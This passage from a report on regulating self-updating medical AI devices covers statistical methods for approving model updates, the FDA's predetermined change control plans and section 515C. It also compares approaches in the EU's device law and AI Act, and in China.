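| Test against the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.956 | 0.802 |
| Test against the original | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.958 | 0.803 |
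| Limit the number of bad approvals | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.952 | 0.801 |
| Limit the ratio | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.954 | 0.802 |

Only the two budgeted policies do well in every column. But they delay improvements, so patients treated in the meantime get older, weaker versions of the device. The final scores don't show this delay. When the manufacturer simply retrained on growing data, average sensitivity over the whole run was about 0.825 under either budgeted policy, compared with 0.922 when the regulator accepted every update automatically.

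The guarantees also assume that the data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each patient is a separate draw from a population that does not change. Feng and colleagues found that the error rates held up when the population changed but the versions kept the same ranking. When the ranking kept reversing, the policy that limits the number of bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for leaving the device unchanged. This is a serious limitation, since a changing population is the main reason for updating a device.

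A moving window also stops counting old errors, so a limit of 0.2 bad approvals per window still allows about two over ten windows. Feng and colleagues concluded that they could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with the automatic policy running in between.

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, did obtain a limit that never expires, though for AI agents that analyse data and not for medical devices. They cap the chance of ever deploying a version whose error rate is too high, however many updates anyone proposes. The share of this risk that each update may use shrinks with the square of its number:

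share of update r ≈ (6/π²) × total risk ÷ r²

The nth update gets 6/(π²n²) of the total risk. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the shares never exceed the total. With a total risk of 0.5%, the first update gets about 0.3% and the tenth about 0.003%. In one experiment, the agent judged whether a drug product delivers its active substance in the same way as a reference product, with a target of wrongly declaring equivalence at most 5% of the time. Without checks, ten rounds of updates pushed that rate as high as 9.8%. With the checks, it stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agent kept 82% of the statistical power achievable with the best valid updates.

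Sun and colleagues can use such strict tests because they simulate fresh data for each one. A pump manufacturer with a trustworthy patient simulator might be able to do the same. The maker of an embolism detector needs real scans labelled by experts, so it has good reason to reuse each one.

### Why a test set wears out

Reusing a test set lets a model become fitted to the patients in it, even if the developer never sees the data. Suppose the developer makes small random changes to the model, submits each one and keeps those that pass. Some will pass because they happen to suit the patients in the test set, and further changes in the same direction will suit those patients even better. The measured score rises while performance on other patients stays the same or falls.

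In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who deliberately reused test data, submitting 50 changes to a model for evaluation on the same 100 cases. The original model was the best possible, so every change made it worse. Each change faced an ordinary statistical test with a 10% error rate. In 75% of runs, the procedure approved at least one inferior model. By the end, it indicated a rise of at least 0.02 in the area under the curve, which had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

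According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), FDA guidance on advance change plans calls for sequestered test data, which manufacturers keep separate from development. This helps, but each test result still reveals a little about the data. Feng and colleagues minimize this leak by releasing only "approved" or "not approved", and they correct for what a developer could learn from those decisions.

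The correction has to cover every model the developer might have proposed. Each proposal can depend on whether the previous ones passed, so three tests involve seven possible models (one, then two, then four) and fifteen tests involve 32,767. Splitting a 10% error rate equally among 32,767 models would leave almost nothing for each. Feng and colleagues recover much of the lost statistical power in two ways. When a version passes, its share of the error rate is reassigned to later tests. The developer can also write down in advance exactly how they would update the model if they received no test results. Real updates that stay close to this plan can overfit the test set only slightly, so they need a smaller correction.

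In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to fifteen tests, the equal split approved an average of two updates, compared with 4.5 when the error rate was passed on and 5.5 when the written plan was added. The final area under the curve was 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 with the equal split. The methods ranked the same, with smaller differences, on real intensive care records used to predict dangerously low blood pressure half an hour ahead. These methods protect against overfitting to the test data, but not against drift.

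Manufacturers could also spend less on fresh labels. Sunaryono describes a method in which experts label only the cases on which the old and new versions disagree. If both versions give the same answer on 960 of 1,000 scans, experts need to label only the other 40 to find out which version is more accurate.

### When the population shifts

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, drops the assumption of a constant population. Her method assumes only that the population cannot change too much in one step, and it adds an option that the earlier policies lacked: the device may decline to give an answer. Declining has a fixed cost, which might represent the expense of sending the scan to a radiologist. The method guarantees that

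average loss ≤ cost of declining + margin

where the loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. This is a limit on average harm over the whole period, whereas the 2019 policies limit the number of bad approvals.

The method runs several approval rules side by side, from accepting every update to always declining, and gives each a weight. After every batch of patients, it multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where λ sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With λ at 1.6, roughly the value in the simulations, the weight of a rule with a loss of 0.1 grows by a factor of about 1.4 per batch relative to that of a rule with a loss of 0.3, and by a factor of about 25 over ten such batches. If every rule that approves updates is performing badly, the weight shifts to the rule that always declines.

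No fixed rule did well in all four simulations. Repeated testing worked when the population was stable and failed when it shifted just after each approval, while a rule designed for hostile conditions did the reverse. Feng's method, which chooses among twelve rules, matched or beat the best fixed rule in every simulation. She also tried it on ten years of intensive care records, predicting deaths in hospital. Over that time, the loss of a locked model rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Her method kept the average loss at about 0.08, but accepting every quarterly update without any test did slightly better, at 0.075. When drift is slow and the manufacturer is competent, testing updates can lead to worse predictions than accepting them all, although nobody can know beforehand that those conditions will hold.

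The guarantee allows the average loss to exceed the loss assigned to declining by a set margin. In the simulations that margin was 60%, so the average loss could in principle be 1.6 times the loss assigned to declining. The device also declines at random, with a probability the method sets, rather than specifically on difficult patients. Declining is safe only if something else can take over, such as a radiologist or, for a pump, its preset baseline rate. Feng writes that without the option to decline, no policy she considered is necessarily safe when the data shift, and neither is locking the original model.

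### Approving the learning procedure

All these rules require a version that stays the same long enough for someone to test it, as versioned updates do. A device that learns continuously has no such version, but the regulator can instead approve its learning procedure if someone can prove that the procedure is safe for any data the device receives.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, offer such a proof for a limited kind of learning. The original model stays as it is, and a thin layer on top adjusts its risk score:

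probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

Changing *a* raises or lowers all the predictions, and changing *b* spreads them out or draws them together. The procedure starts with values of *a* and *b* that reproduce the original model, along with a stated degree of confidence in those values. It then uses Bayes' rule to adjust them slightly after each confirmed diagnosis. A more complex version also uses the score from a second model, which the manufacturer keeps retraining, and learns how much weight to give each model.

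Two quantities replace the two errors of an ordinary test. Type I regret is how much worse the learning device does, on average, than the locked original would have done. Type II regret is how far it falls short of the best adjustments anyone could have chosen with hindsight. The limit on Type I regret holds for any sequence of patients, and for the simplest form of the procedure it shrinks as patients accumulate, roughly in proportion to

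(d/T) × log(1 + T/d)

where *d* is the number of adjustable values and *T* the number of patients. With two adjustable values, going from 50 patients to 500 makes this about six times smaller. The proof requires that the procedure can always return to the original model, so the original score must remain among its inputs. Here a way back to the baseline is a condition of the mathematics.

Feng and colleagues tested the procedure by predicting chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in 108,002 hospital admissions between 2012 and 2020. Diagnoses became less common over those years, and the procedure gradually lowered its predictions to match. Combining the original model with a regularly retrained one raised the average area under the curve from 0.904 to 0.925. Retraining alone reached 0.924, so the guarantee did not reduce accuracy, and the combined predictions were closer to the true rates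 of disease.

The guarantee covers only the average over time. When the researchers made the retrained model deteriorate suddenly in a simulation, the combined device got worse before it recovered, and the guarantee doesn't protect patients treated in that interval. It also doesn't cover every group of patients. In another simulation, adjusting for the whole population improved calibration in both a large and a small subgroup, but left the error more than three times as high in the small one. The limit loosens as the number of adjustable values grows, so it would be of little use for a neural network that retrains all its parameters. Finally, the procedure needs true outcomes, which are hard to obtain if doctors act on the prediction and prevent the event.

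### Limits and tests inside the device

A regulator can also approve the range within which a device may change. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for their agents. If software can only choose among a fixed set of decision rules, testing the worst case is enough, where an error by any one rule counts as an error by the software. Later changes in how the software chooses then need no new test. Testing each rule separately can understate the combined error rate. In their example, two statistical tests each had an error rate of about 5%, but software that could try the second whenever the first failed had a rate of 5.9%. Similarly, a pump that is safe at every fixed setting in its range may not be safe when it moves between settings. Limits also can't prevent a poor choice inside the range, such as a permitted dose that is wrong for the wearer at that moment.

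The remaining option is for the device to keep treating patients with a frozen version while a copy learns in the background. The copy takes over only if it passes a test built into the device. This is still continuous learning, because no person intervenes. All the earlier problems still arise, but sooner. A device that tests a new copy every night runs 365 tests a year. If every copy were harmful and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly accepting one, the device would be practically certain to accept a harmful copy within the year. A fixed set of test cases would also quickly become unreliable through reuse.

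Martin Haimerl, in a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence Research Impact on Key Industries* (Christ and Quint, 2020), objects that such a test may measure the wrong thing. He gives the example of an intensive care monitor that learns when to raise an alarm. Staff who see a crisis coming may give a drug early, and the monitor may learn to recognise the patient's response to the drug instead of the crisis. It would score well on the stored data. But once staff came to rely on the alarm, they would wait for it before giving the drug, and without the drug the alarm would not sound. Even if the alarm did become more accurate, it could do harm by making staff less attentive.

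Haimerl concludes that the built-in test is a feature of the device and needs validation like any other. He proposes that regulators first clear the device with automatic updating restricted or switched off. The manufacturer would then collect evidence from clinical use on whether better test scores go with better care, and apply for clearance of the automatic test in a second round. This would delay continuous learning by at least one review, but that seems justified where a test score is the only check on a changed model before it is used on patients.

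## How does the United States approve changes in advance?

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA approves along with the device, lists what the manufacturer intends to change, how it will test each change and what result the change must achieve. A manufacturer that follows the plan can release the changes without seeking FDA approval again. As with the statistical acceptance rules, the regulator reviews the rule once and the manufacturer then applies it. But the FDA does not prescribe a particular rule, so how well patients are protected depends on what each manufacturer proposes and the reviewers accept.

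### From discussion paper to law

The FDA first described such plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Bloomberg Law reported that spring that a plan could cover expected changes to a device's performance, its data inputs or even its intended use. Manufacturers would also have to monitor how the device performed in practice.

In December 2022 Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medical products. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) summarises the section's provisions. A change that would normally need a new 510(k) or a premarket approval supplement does not need one if it is consistent with an approved plan. The device must keep its intended use, a stricter limit than in the 2019 proposal, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially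 equivalent to the older device it was compared with. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes, require particular labelling, and require the manufacturer to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

If another company bases its 510(k) on a device updated under a plan, it must compare its product with the version that existed before any of those updates. Otherwise, a new device could reach the market because it resembled a version that the FDA had never examined. The updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

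FDA staff explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that Section 515C applies to every kind of device. They also stressed that plans are optional, so a manufacturer can still submit each significant change separately. The section covers the premarket approval and 510(k) routes. For the De Novo route, the FDA relies on a different part of the Act and expects to write special requirements for each new type of device that has a plan.

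The FDA issued draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version on 4 December 2024. In response to comments, the agency widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general, specified which kinds of submission can include a plan, and allowed more types of change. Healthcare Dive described the final version as largely consistent with the draft, apart from a new section on version control and maintenance.

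The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The web page for the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) doesn't list what changed, but it describes the same three-part plan and the same three routes to market as the December text. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) also describes a decision flowchart and example scenarios like those in the earlier version. The basic approach therefore seems unchanged, although details may differ.

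The FDA's separate draft from August 2024 covers plans for devices of all kinds. Finalising it was apparently among the device centre's priorities for 2026, according to HLC's *AI as health care*. Regulators elsewhere can draw on a finished IMDRF document about such plans, described in RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's guidance is not binding. When the FDA writes that a manufacturer "should" do something, it is recommending an approach, and the manufacturer may take another that satisfies the law. The three-part structure below is one such recommendation from the December 2024 text.

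The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA asks for a limited number of specific, testable changes. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will implement the changes, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. It has four components:

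1. Data management covers where new data will come from, how experts will label them, and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the developers.
2. Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a sign of drift.
3. Performance evaluation covers the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance.
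4. Update procedures cover how the new version reaches users, what they learn about it, and how the manufacturer monitors it afterwards.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Two changes that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a manufacturer might retrain the embolism detector to miss fewer clots and also allow it to run on a noisier scanner. Each change alone might cause a tolerable number of false alarms, but together they might cause enough for radiologists to start ignoring the alarms.

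Some of these recommendations address problems that the statistical research identified. The FDA recommends testing a new version against both the original device and the latest version, which guards against bio-creep and the loss of earlier improvements. It also asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about those data. It does not specify an error rate, a correction for repeated tests or a minimum number of patients, so reviewers have to judge these for each device.

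The manufacturer performs the tests and decides whether the results meet the criteria. It must keep records of both in its quality system, the set of procedures that govern how it designs and makes its products. The FDA's power to refuse a plan because of a poor quality system depends on the route to market. In a premarket approval application, the FDA must refuse the plan if the manufacturing methods or controls do not conform to the quality rules. For a 510(k), it can generally refuse only if the failure to follow those rules is substantially likely to present a serious risk to health. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, where the FDA's power is weaker.

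### An example: ventilator settings

The FDA illustrates its guidance with six hypothetical devices. One is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a clinician then enters into the machine. The manufacturer did not have enough data on patients with a particular condition when it applied for approval, so it plans to retrain the model for these patients later, with adjustments for individual sites. It aims to keep variability within ±x% for both tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath) and minute volume (the amount in a minute). The FDA doesn't specify x in the example but expects a real plan to give specific criteria whenever possible.

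The change goes from plan to release as follows:

1. The manufacturer describes the change in its original application, together with the test methods and the acceptance criteria. These include criteria for patient outcomes and for adverse events that inaccurate settings could cause.
2. The FDA reviews the plan and approves it with the device.
3. The manufacturer collects data on patients with the condition and retrains the model.
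4. It tests the new version by the methods in the protocol. In the example, the recommendations become more reliable and precise, and the results for outcomes and adverse events meet the criteria.
5. It installs the new version only at the sites concerned, and updates the labelling to explain how the model accounts for local experience and for how common the condition is there.
6. It records the change in its quality system and makes no new submission.

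In a second version of the story, the manufacturer retrains the model for the same purpose but cannot use the reference standard named in the protocol. A reference standard is the method for establishing the right answer in each case, such as the judgement of a panel of specialists. The manufacturer uses a different one, so it needs a new submission even if the model meets the goal, because the FDA had accepted both the goal and the method.

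The example is unusually demanding because it requires evidence about patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. Outcome data may be hard to collect for a small group at a single site. If 100 patients use the new version without a particular adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The manufacturer could combine data from several sites, but the combined result would be weaker evidence about a version tailored to one of them. Clinicians may also override the software, so the outcomes partly reflect their judgement.

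### Which changes a plan can cover

The FDA describes three kinds of change that may be suitable for approval in advance. The first is an improvement in measured performance after retraining on the same type of data. The second is the addition of new inputs, such as images from another manufacturer's scanner or the patient's age. The third is some changes in use, such as tailoring the device to a group of patients within the population the FDA originally approved it for.

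The law requires the device to keep its intended use, and it should generally keep its indications for use as well. Small changes to the indications are possible, such as naming an additional device that can be used with it. A plan should not include changes too minor to need a submission, which the manufacturer only documents.

The other five examples show where the line falls.

| Device | Change made under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
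|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones with cameras that meet set specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Retraining to raise sensitivity and specificity | Claiming better performance in a subset of children |
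| Feeding tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Imaging system sold with a drug | Faster detection without loss of accuracy | Use in a new population or with a different dose |

In the intensive care example, the manufacturer retrains the monitor as planned and finds that it can now predict trouble before it starts. This ability was not planned, and the protocol has no method for testing it, so the manufacturer cannot advertise it without a new submission. The requirement is stricter in the ultrasound example, where the FDA had already approved the device for children and the manufacturer only wants to state that it now works better for some of them. The manufacturer still needs a new submission because the plan did not mention that change.

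Changing the plan usually requires a submission too. So does any other significant change to the device, and the manufacturer must then resubmit the plan for the modified device. The FDA does not intend to repeat its review of changes already made under the plan, but it asks for a summary of them so that it knows the device's current state. If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree on a plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA may still approve the device.

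### When a change fails its test

The manufacturer should promise in the protocol to record any failure and not release the failed change. It can leave the existing version in use, because skipping a planned change does not violate the plan. If it released the failed version, it would violate the plan, and the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded". The FDA could then seize the device or seek a court order.

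As an exception, the manufacturer may repeat a failed test if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This is sensible if, for instance, a corrupted file spoiled the first result. But the manufacturer conducts the investigation and has a reason to find such a cause. If a harmful update has a 5% chance of passing one test, allowing one retest on fresh data after any failure raises its overall chance of passing to almost 10%. A plan could limit this risk by stating in advance how many retests the manufacturer may run and what evidence would justify them.

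These rules apply before release. For problems that appear afterwards, the FDA asks how the manufacturer will respond to unexpected performance deficiencies and track adverse events for each update. The last of its nine example questions about monitoring is whether there will be "criteria and/or a plan to roll-back an update", if applicable. The FDA doesn't recommend a particular trigger or time limit for a rollback, or a test of whether the older version still works. It also says that not every question will apply to every device, so a manufacturer can get a plan approved without a rollback procedure if the reviewers agree that the device doesn't need one.

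### Automatic and local changes

The guidance covers continuous learning as well as versioned updates. The FDA writes that it "will consider" plans for continuous learning, but notes the added complexity. It suggests that manufacturers limit what automatic updates can do, and recommends that they discuss their plans with reviewers before applying. None of the guidance's six examples involves an automatic update. The FDA also recommends that developers have no access to test data, but doesn't explain how this would work for a device that tests and updates itself inside a hospital. A manufacturer can therefore submit a plan for a continuously learning device, but has little indication of what evidence would be enough.

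The FDA may not have approved any device whose general model retrains itself in use. When the final guidance appeared in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market as "locked". The iLet insulin pump comes close, but it learns only about its own wearer, within a fixed procedure.

Headlines that call software "self-updating" can be misleading, because the word is not evidence that the software learns by itself. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026), a blog post from August, apparently concerns GE HealthCare's clearance for its MIM Contour software. The post's summary approvingly describes regulators letting AI evolve without making developers "restart the bureaucratic clock". That would fit an ordinary plan under which the company retrains the software and releases new versions.

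Local changes have more detailed rules than automatic ones. A manufacturer may propose different changes for different hospitals or even individual patients if it explains which local conditions justify them. The labelling should then describe the version each site has. The FDA also asks whether users can decline an update, and whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences.

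Some evidence suggests that local versions could be worth the trouble. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, trained models to find a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from three US hospitals, then retrained each model on 5,000 X-rays from one of the other hospitals. A model from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland had an area under the curve of 0.645 at a Boston hospital, and retraining raised this to 0.883 but lowered its score at its original hospital from 0.835 to 0.691. Across all six combinations, retraining raised the score by an average of 0.075 at the new hospital and lowered it by an average of 0.176 at the original one.

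A manufacturer that released the retrained model everywhere would have harmed patients at the first hospital. Installing it only in Boston would have avoided this, as in the ventilator example. But the researchers retrained only on images from the new site, and a model trained on images from both hospitals might have done well at both. Local versions also require more tests, and each test is another chance to wrongly accept a harmful version.

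### How many devices use plans

Wu and colleagues also examined how often manufacturers updated their devices before the FDA finalised its guidance on plans. They traced 416 AI devices through 567 FDA approvals up to July 2023. Manufacturers had reported at least one update to 101 of the devices, but had reported retraining only six of the 416 (1.4%) on new data. They more often gave a device an additional task, such as finding fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist, which they did in 55 cases.

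After correcting for newer devices having had less time to receive an update, the researchers estimated that the chance of any update was about 20% after two years and 35% after seven. The chance of reported retraining levelled off at 1.7%. The true figure may be higher, because 22 devices had unspecified changes to their models and minor changes may never have needed an approval. Wu and colleagues suggest that manufacturers earn more from new features than from better performance at an old task. They also mention the costs of data, computing and regulatory review. A plan reduces the cost of review, but a company has little reason to write one if it doesn't expect to profit from retraining.

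The number of AI devices has grown considerably since then. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) counts 1,247, of which 1,195 came through the 510(k) route. *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026), a company press release on PR Urgent News, gives a total of 1,451 by the end of 2025, including a record 295 that year. These totals include devices without plans. The number approved with plans is less clear, though lawyers at a 2025 conference discussed trends in such devices (Morgan Lewis, *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel*, 2025).

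Retrained devices may also become harder to count. Wu and colleagues found updates by looking for new FDA approvals, and an update made under a plan doesn't produce one. If retraining under plans became common, the same method could still find almost no updates. Researchers would have to search each product's labelling and release notes, or the FDA would have to collect and publish the updates itself.

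### Changes that nobody can foresee

A plan can only cover changes that the manufacturer thought of before approval. If a new disease alters the appearance of chest scans, the maker of an embolism detector may need to retrain it in a way that the plan doesn't cover. The maker would face the same review and delay as a manufacturer without a plan. Plans can reduce this problem by describing a category of change. The skin lesion plan, for instance, covers any phone with a suitable camera, including phones that did not exist when the FDA approved it. But a broader category needs more testing, and the FDA has to be able to judge in advance that every change within it would be safe.

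Kim, a legal scholar at Ohio State University, makes the deeper objection that plans work well for fixing ordinary software but less well for retraining a model. Programmers fixing ordinary software know which function they are changing and what should happen, whereas retraining has less predictable effects. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained a language model, varying only the random starting values of its final layer. The accuracy of the resulting models differed by tens of percentage points. A description of the planned retraining may therefore reveal little about the resulting model.

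The best reply to Kim's objection is that the manufacturer has to test the finished model, however it was trained, so a poor model from one random start should fail. The FDA also distinguishes between tuning data, which developers use to choose among candidate models, and test data, which they use only to measure the result. A manufacturer can train twenty versions, choose one with the tuning data and then test that one. This answers the objection as long as the test is good enough, but Kim doubts that it is. The FDA has no explicit standards for validating AI devices, and he cites a review in which over half the validation studies behind approved devices did not even report their sample size.

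Many plans will compare updates with the device the FDA first approved. If that device was poorly tested, proof that an update is no worse would give patients little assurance. Kim cites a finding that a clinical trial was disclosed for only 3% of approved AI devices. He proposes that an AI device should qualify for the 510(k) route only if it performs at least as well as its predecessor on recent data that its developers did not use for training. The same test would give a plan a more reliable baseline. Plans may be even harder to write for devices that generate free text, and the FDA (2026) was still asking in August for advice on how to evaluate generative AI devices.

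### What the public can see

The FDA normally publishes a summary of its decision when a manufacturer submits a change for approval, but not when the manufacturer makes a change under a plan. The FDA recommends that the public summary of the original device describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. It also recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that the device has a plan, and update the labelling as changes take effect to describe them and the device's current performance. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which could include the details an outside researcher would need to judge a test.

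The older system was not very open either. Of the six retrained devices that Wu and colleagues found, only three came with any information about the amount of new data. The public document for one product, which measures calcium in the heart's arteries, said only that "the algorithm was retrained on a larger database". A well-written public summary of a plan could be more informative, because readers would know the acceptance criteria before the manufacturer had any results. They would still need the results to see whether an update passed comfortably or only just. Section 515C allows the FDA to require labelling for safe and effective use, so the agency could require more disclosure than it now recommends, at least where users need the information to use the device safely.

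### Injury claims after a device has changed

People injured by a product in the United States can usually sue its manufacturer under state law. But the Supreme Court has held that federal law generally preempts, or overrides, such claims against makers of devices with premarket approval, partly so that juries do not second-guess the FDA's judgement about safety. If a device has changed since the FDA examined it, an injured patient could argue that the manufacturer is no longer protected.

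Lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Law in 2019 disagreed about this. Nathan Brown, who advises companies on FDA matters, argued that manufacturers should keep their protection as long as changes stay within the scope of the approval, because the FDA would be approving the method as much as the device. David Ferrera, who leads a product liability practice, thought it unclear whether the new kind of review would be rigorous enough. Lawrence Centola, another product liability lawyer, saw a "gray area" and expected manufacturers to face state claims once a device left the approved limits.

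Section 515C, which came later, strengthens Brown's argument because the FDA can now approve a plan, and changes consistent with that plan need no further approval. A patient could still reply that the FDA never saw the version that caused the injury, and that the manufacturer alone decided it had passed. The manufacturer's position would be much weaker if it had departed from the plan, because it would have sold a version that the FDA had not authorised in any form.

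For now the question affects few AI devices, because this protection depends on premarket approval. Kim counts only 16 AI devices in class III, the class that normally requires such approval. The question would matter more if implants such as brain stimulators began to learn, since they usually need premarket approval and patients cannot simply stop using them.

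## How do other countries treat devices that keep changing?

Most regulators let a manufacturer retrain a device and release a new version, but they differ on who must examine that version and whether it can be cleared in advance. China forbids devices from learning while in use, but the European Union does not. The EU's AI Act will exempt some planned changes from a new assessment, but EU device law has no matching exemption yet. Japan and Canada already accept plans for future changes, as the United States does.

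### Changes under the EU's device law

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the notified body that approved a device's technical documentation must also approve any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. For many lower-risk devices, the notified body mainly certifies the manufacturer's quality system, and the manufacturer must tell the notified body about substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers.

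The regulation has no special rule for devices that learn in use. An embolism detector that retrained itself every night would therefore be legal in principle, but each night's change could affect performance and so need approval first. The manufacturer could try to persuade the notified body to treat the learning procedure as part of the approved design. Atmaca and colleagues found a lack of guidance on continuous validation, so the manufacturer would have little official guidance to cite.

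The term "significant change" comes from the regulation's transitional rules. Devices certified under the older EU directives can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, as long as the manufacturer makes no significant change to their design or intended purpose. Under official guidance, a changed algorithm can count as significant, and so can a closed loop that replaces a decision the user used to make. The manufacturer of an older detector may therefore prefer to leave it unchanged, even if its performance is declining.

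### Planned changes under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second test for high-risk AI systems. A medical device falls into this class if it needs a notified body's assessment and either uses AI for a safety function or is itself AI software. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after reaching the market, a change to it or its performance does not count as a substantial modification when the provider (here, the manufacturer) determined the change in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation.

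This exception in Article 43(4) covers only the assessment under the AI Act. The same update could still need the notified body's approval under the Medical Device Regulation before the manufacturer can release it.

It is also unclear which devices "continue to learn". The phrase clearly fits a detector that retrains itself in a hospital, but it fits less well if the company retrains the detector once a year and locks each version while it is in service. Even so, the Act defines a substantial modification as one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, so a yearly update described at that stage should not need reassessment either.

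The Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant. It does not specify how a manufacturer should test each change or what result is good enough. The FDA's guidance at least calls for a test method and acceptance criteria in the manufacturer's plan.

### What applies in December 2026

Article 43(4) has no practical effect on medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments postponed until 2 August 2028 both the main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products and the rule that classes such products as high-risk. Article 43 is in a part of the Act that applies earlier, but it has no medical devices to cover until that rule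 classes them as high-risk under the Act in 2028.

For now, manufacturers of AI devices mainly have to follow the Medical Device Regulation. Some general parts of the AI Act already apply, including the bans on certain practices and a duty to support AI literacy among staff.

Medical devices remain in the group of products that the high-risk rules will cover directly, since the amendments removed only machinery from it. To reduce duplication, the Commission must adopt further acts by 2 August 2027 specifying where the AI Act's duties can be limited because device law already gives equivalent protection. These acts can limit only the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so they cannot change the exception in Article 43(4).

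The rules for products already on sale could discourage updates. If a manufacturer first sells a model of device before 2 August 2028, the high-risk rules will generally apply to that model only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council say that one unit lawfully on the market by then is enough for this exemption to cover later units of the same model. They do not say whether retraining the same neural network on newer scans counts as a significant design change.

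If it is, a company that improves an old detector will have to meet all the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that lets its detector get worse will not. The first company could not easily rely on Article 43(4), which covers changes set out at an initial assessment, because the old detector never had one under the AI Act. Old systems intended for public authorities, which might include devices made for some public hospitals, have less protection because they must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

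### The proposed revision of EU device law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would bring advance plans for changes into the device law itself. Notified bodies would have to sort changes into those a manufacturer can make without telling them, those it must report but can make without approval, and those that need approval first. "Where appropriate", the notified body and the manufacturer would agree on a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer could then make the agreed changes without new approval, as Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* explains.

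In the United States, one agency accepts plans for changing devices after approval, but in Europe each notified body would negotiate its own plans with manufacturers. The European Commission counted 51 notified bodies under the Medical Device Regulation in December 2025, and its evaluation found that they and national authorities did not apply the law consistently enough. Without common criteria, one body might accept a plan to retrain a detector on any new CT scanner while another required separate approval for each one, and manufacturers could then choose the more lenient body.

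The proposal would also move medical devices to the group of products that the AI Act mostly leaves to their own sector's law, so Article 43 would not apply to them. If the proposal passes in this form, plans under the device law would replace the AI Act's exception before many manufacturers had used it.

The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) strongly supports simpler rules on changes. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants the AI Act to keep applying to devices as it does now, including its requirements on transparency, accuracy and robustness. It argues that further guidance can help manufacturers without changing the law again. Protection need not weaken if the AI Act stops applying directly to devices, provided the device law gains equivalent requirements, but the doctors would have to trust that those requirements will be added.

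None of this is law yet. According to the Council of the EU's progress report of June 2026, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), the member states had not agreed on a common position, although several supported a single framework for AI devices. The Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027, and the Council and Parliament must then agree on a text.

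### China

China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), has the clearest rule on devices that learn in use. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, report that it requires the algorithm to be locked and does not allow adaptive learning while a device is in service. This may or may not rule out an insulin pump that tunes itself to its wearer, depending on what the NMPA counts as the pump's input.

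A manufacturer can still retrain the model and release a new version. The NMPA's review guideline for AI devices divides such changes into two kinds:

- An algorithm-driven change alters the algorithm itself, for example by using a different type of neural network. The NMPA normally treats it as major, and the manufacturer must submit it for review.
- A data-driven change comes from adding training data. It is major if performance differs from that of the last registered version by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise it is minor, and the manufacturer handles it in its own quality system.

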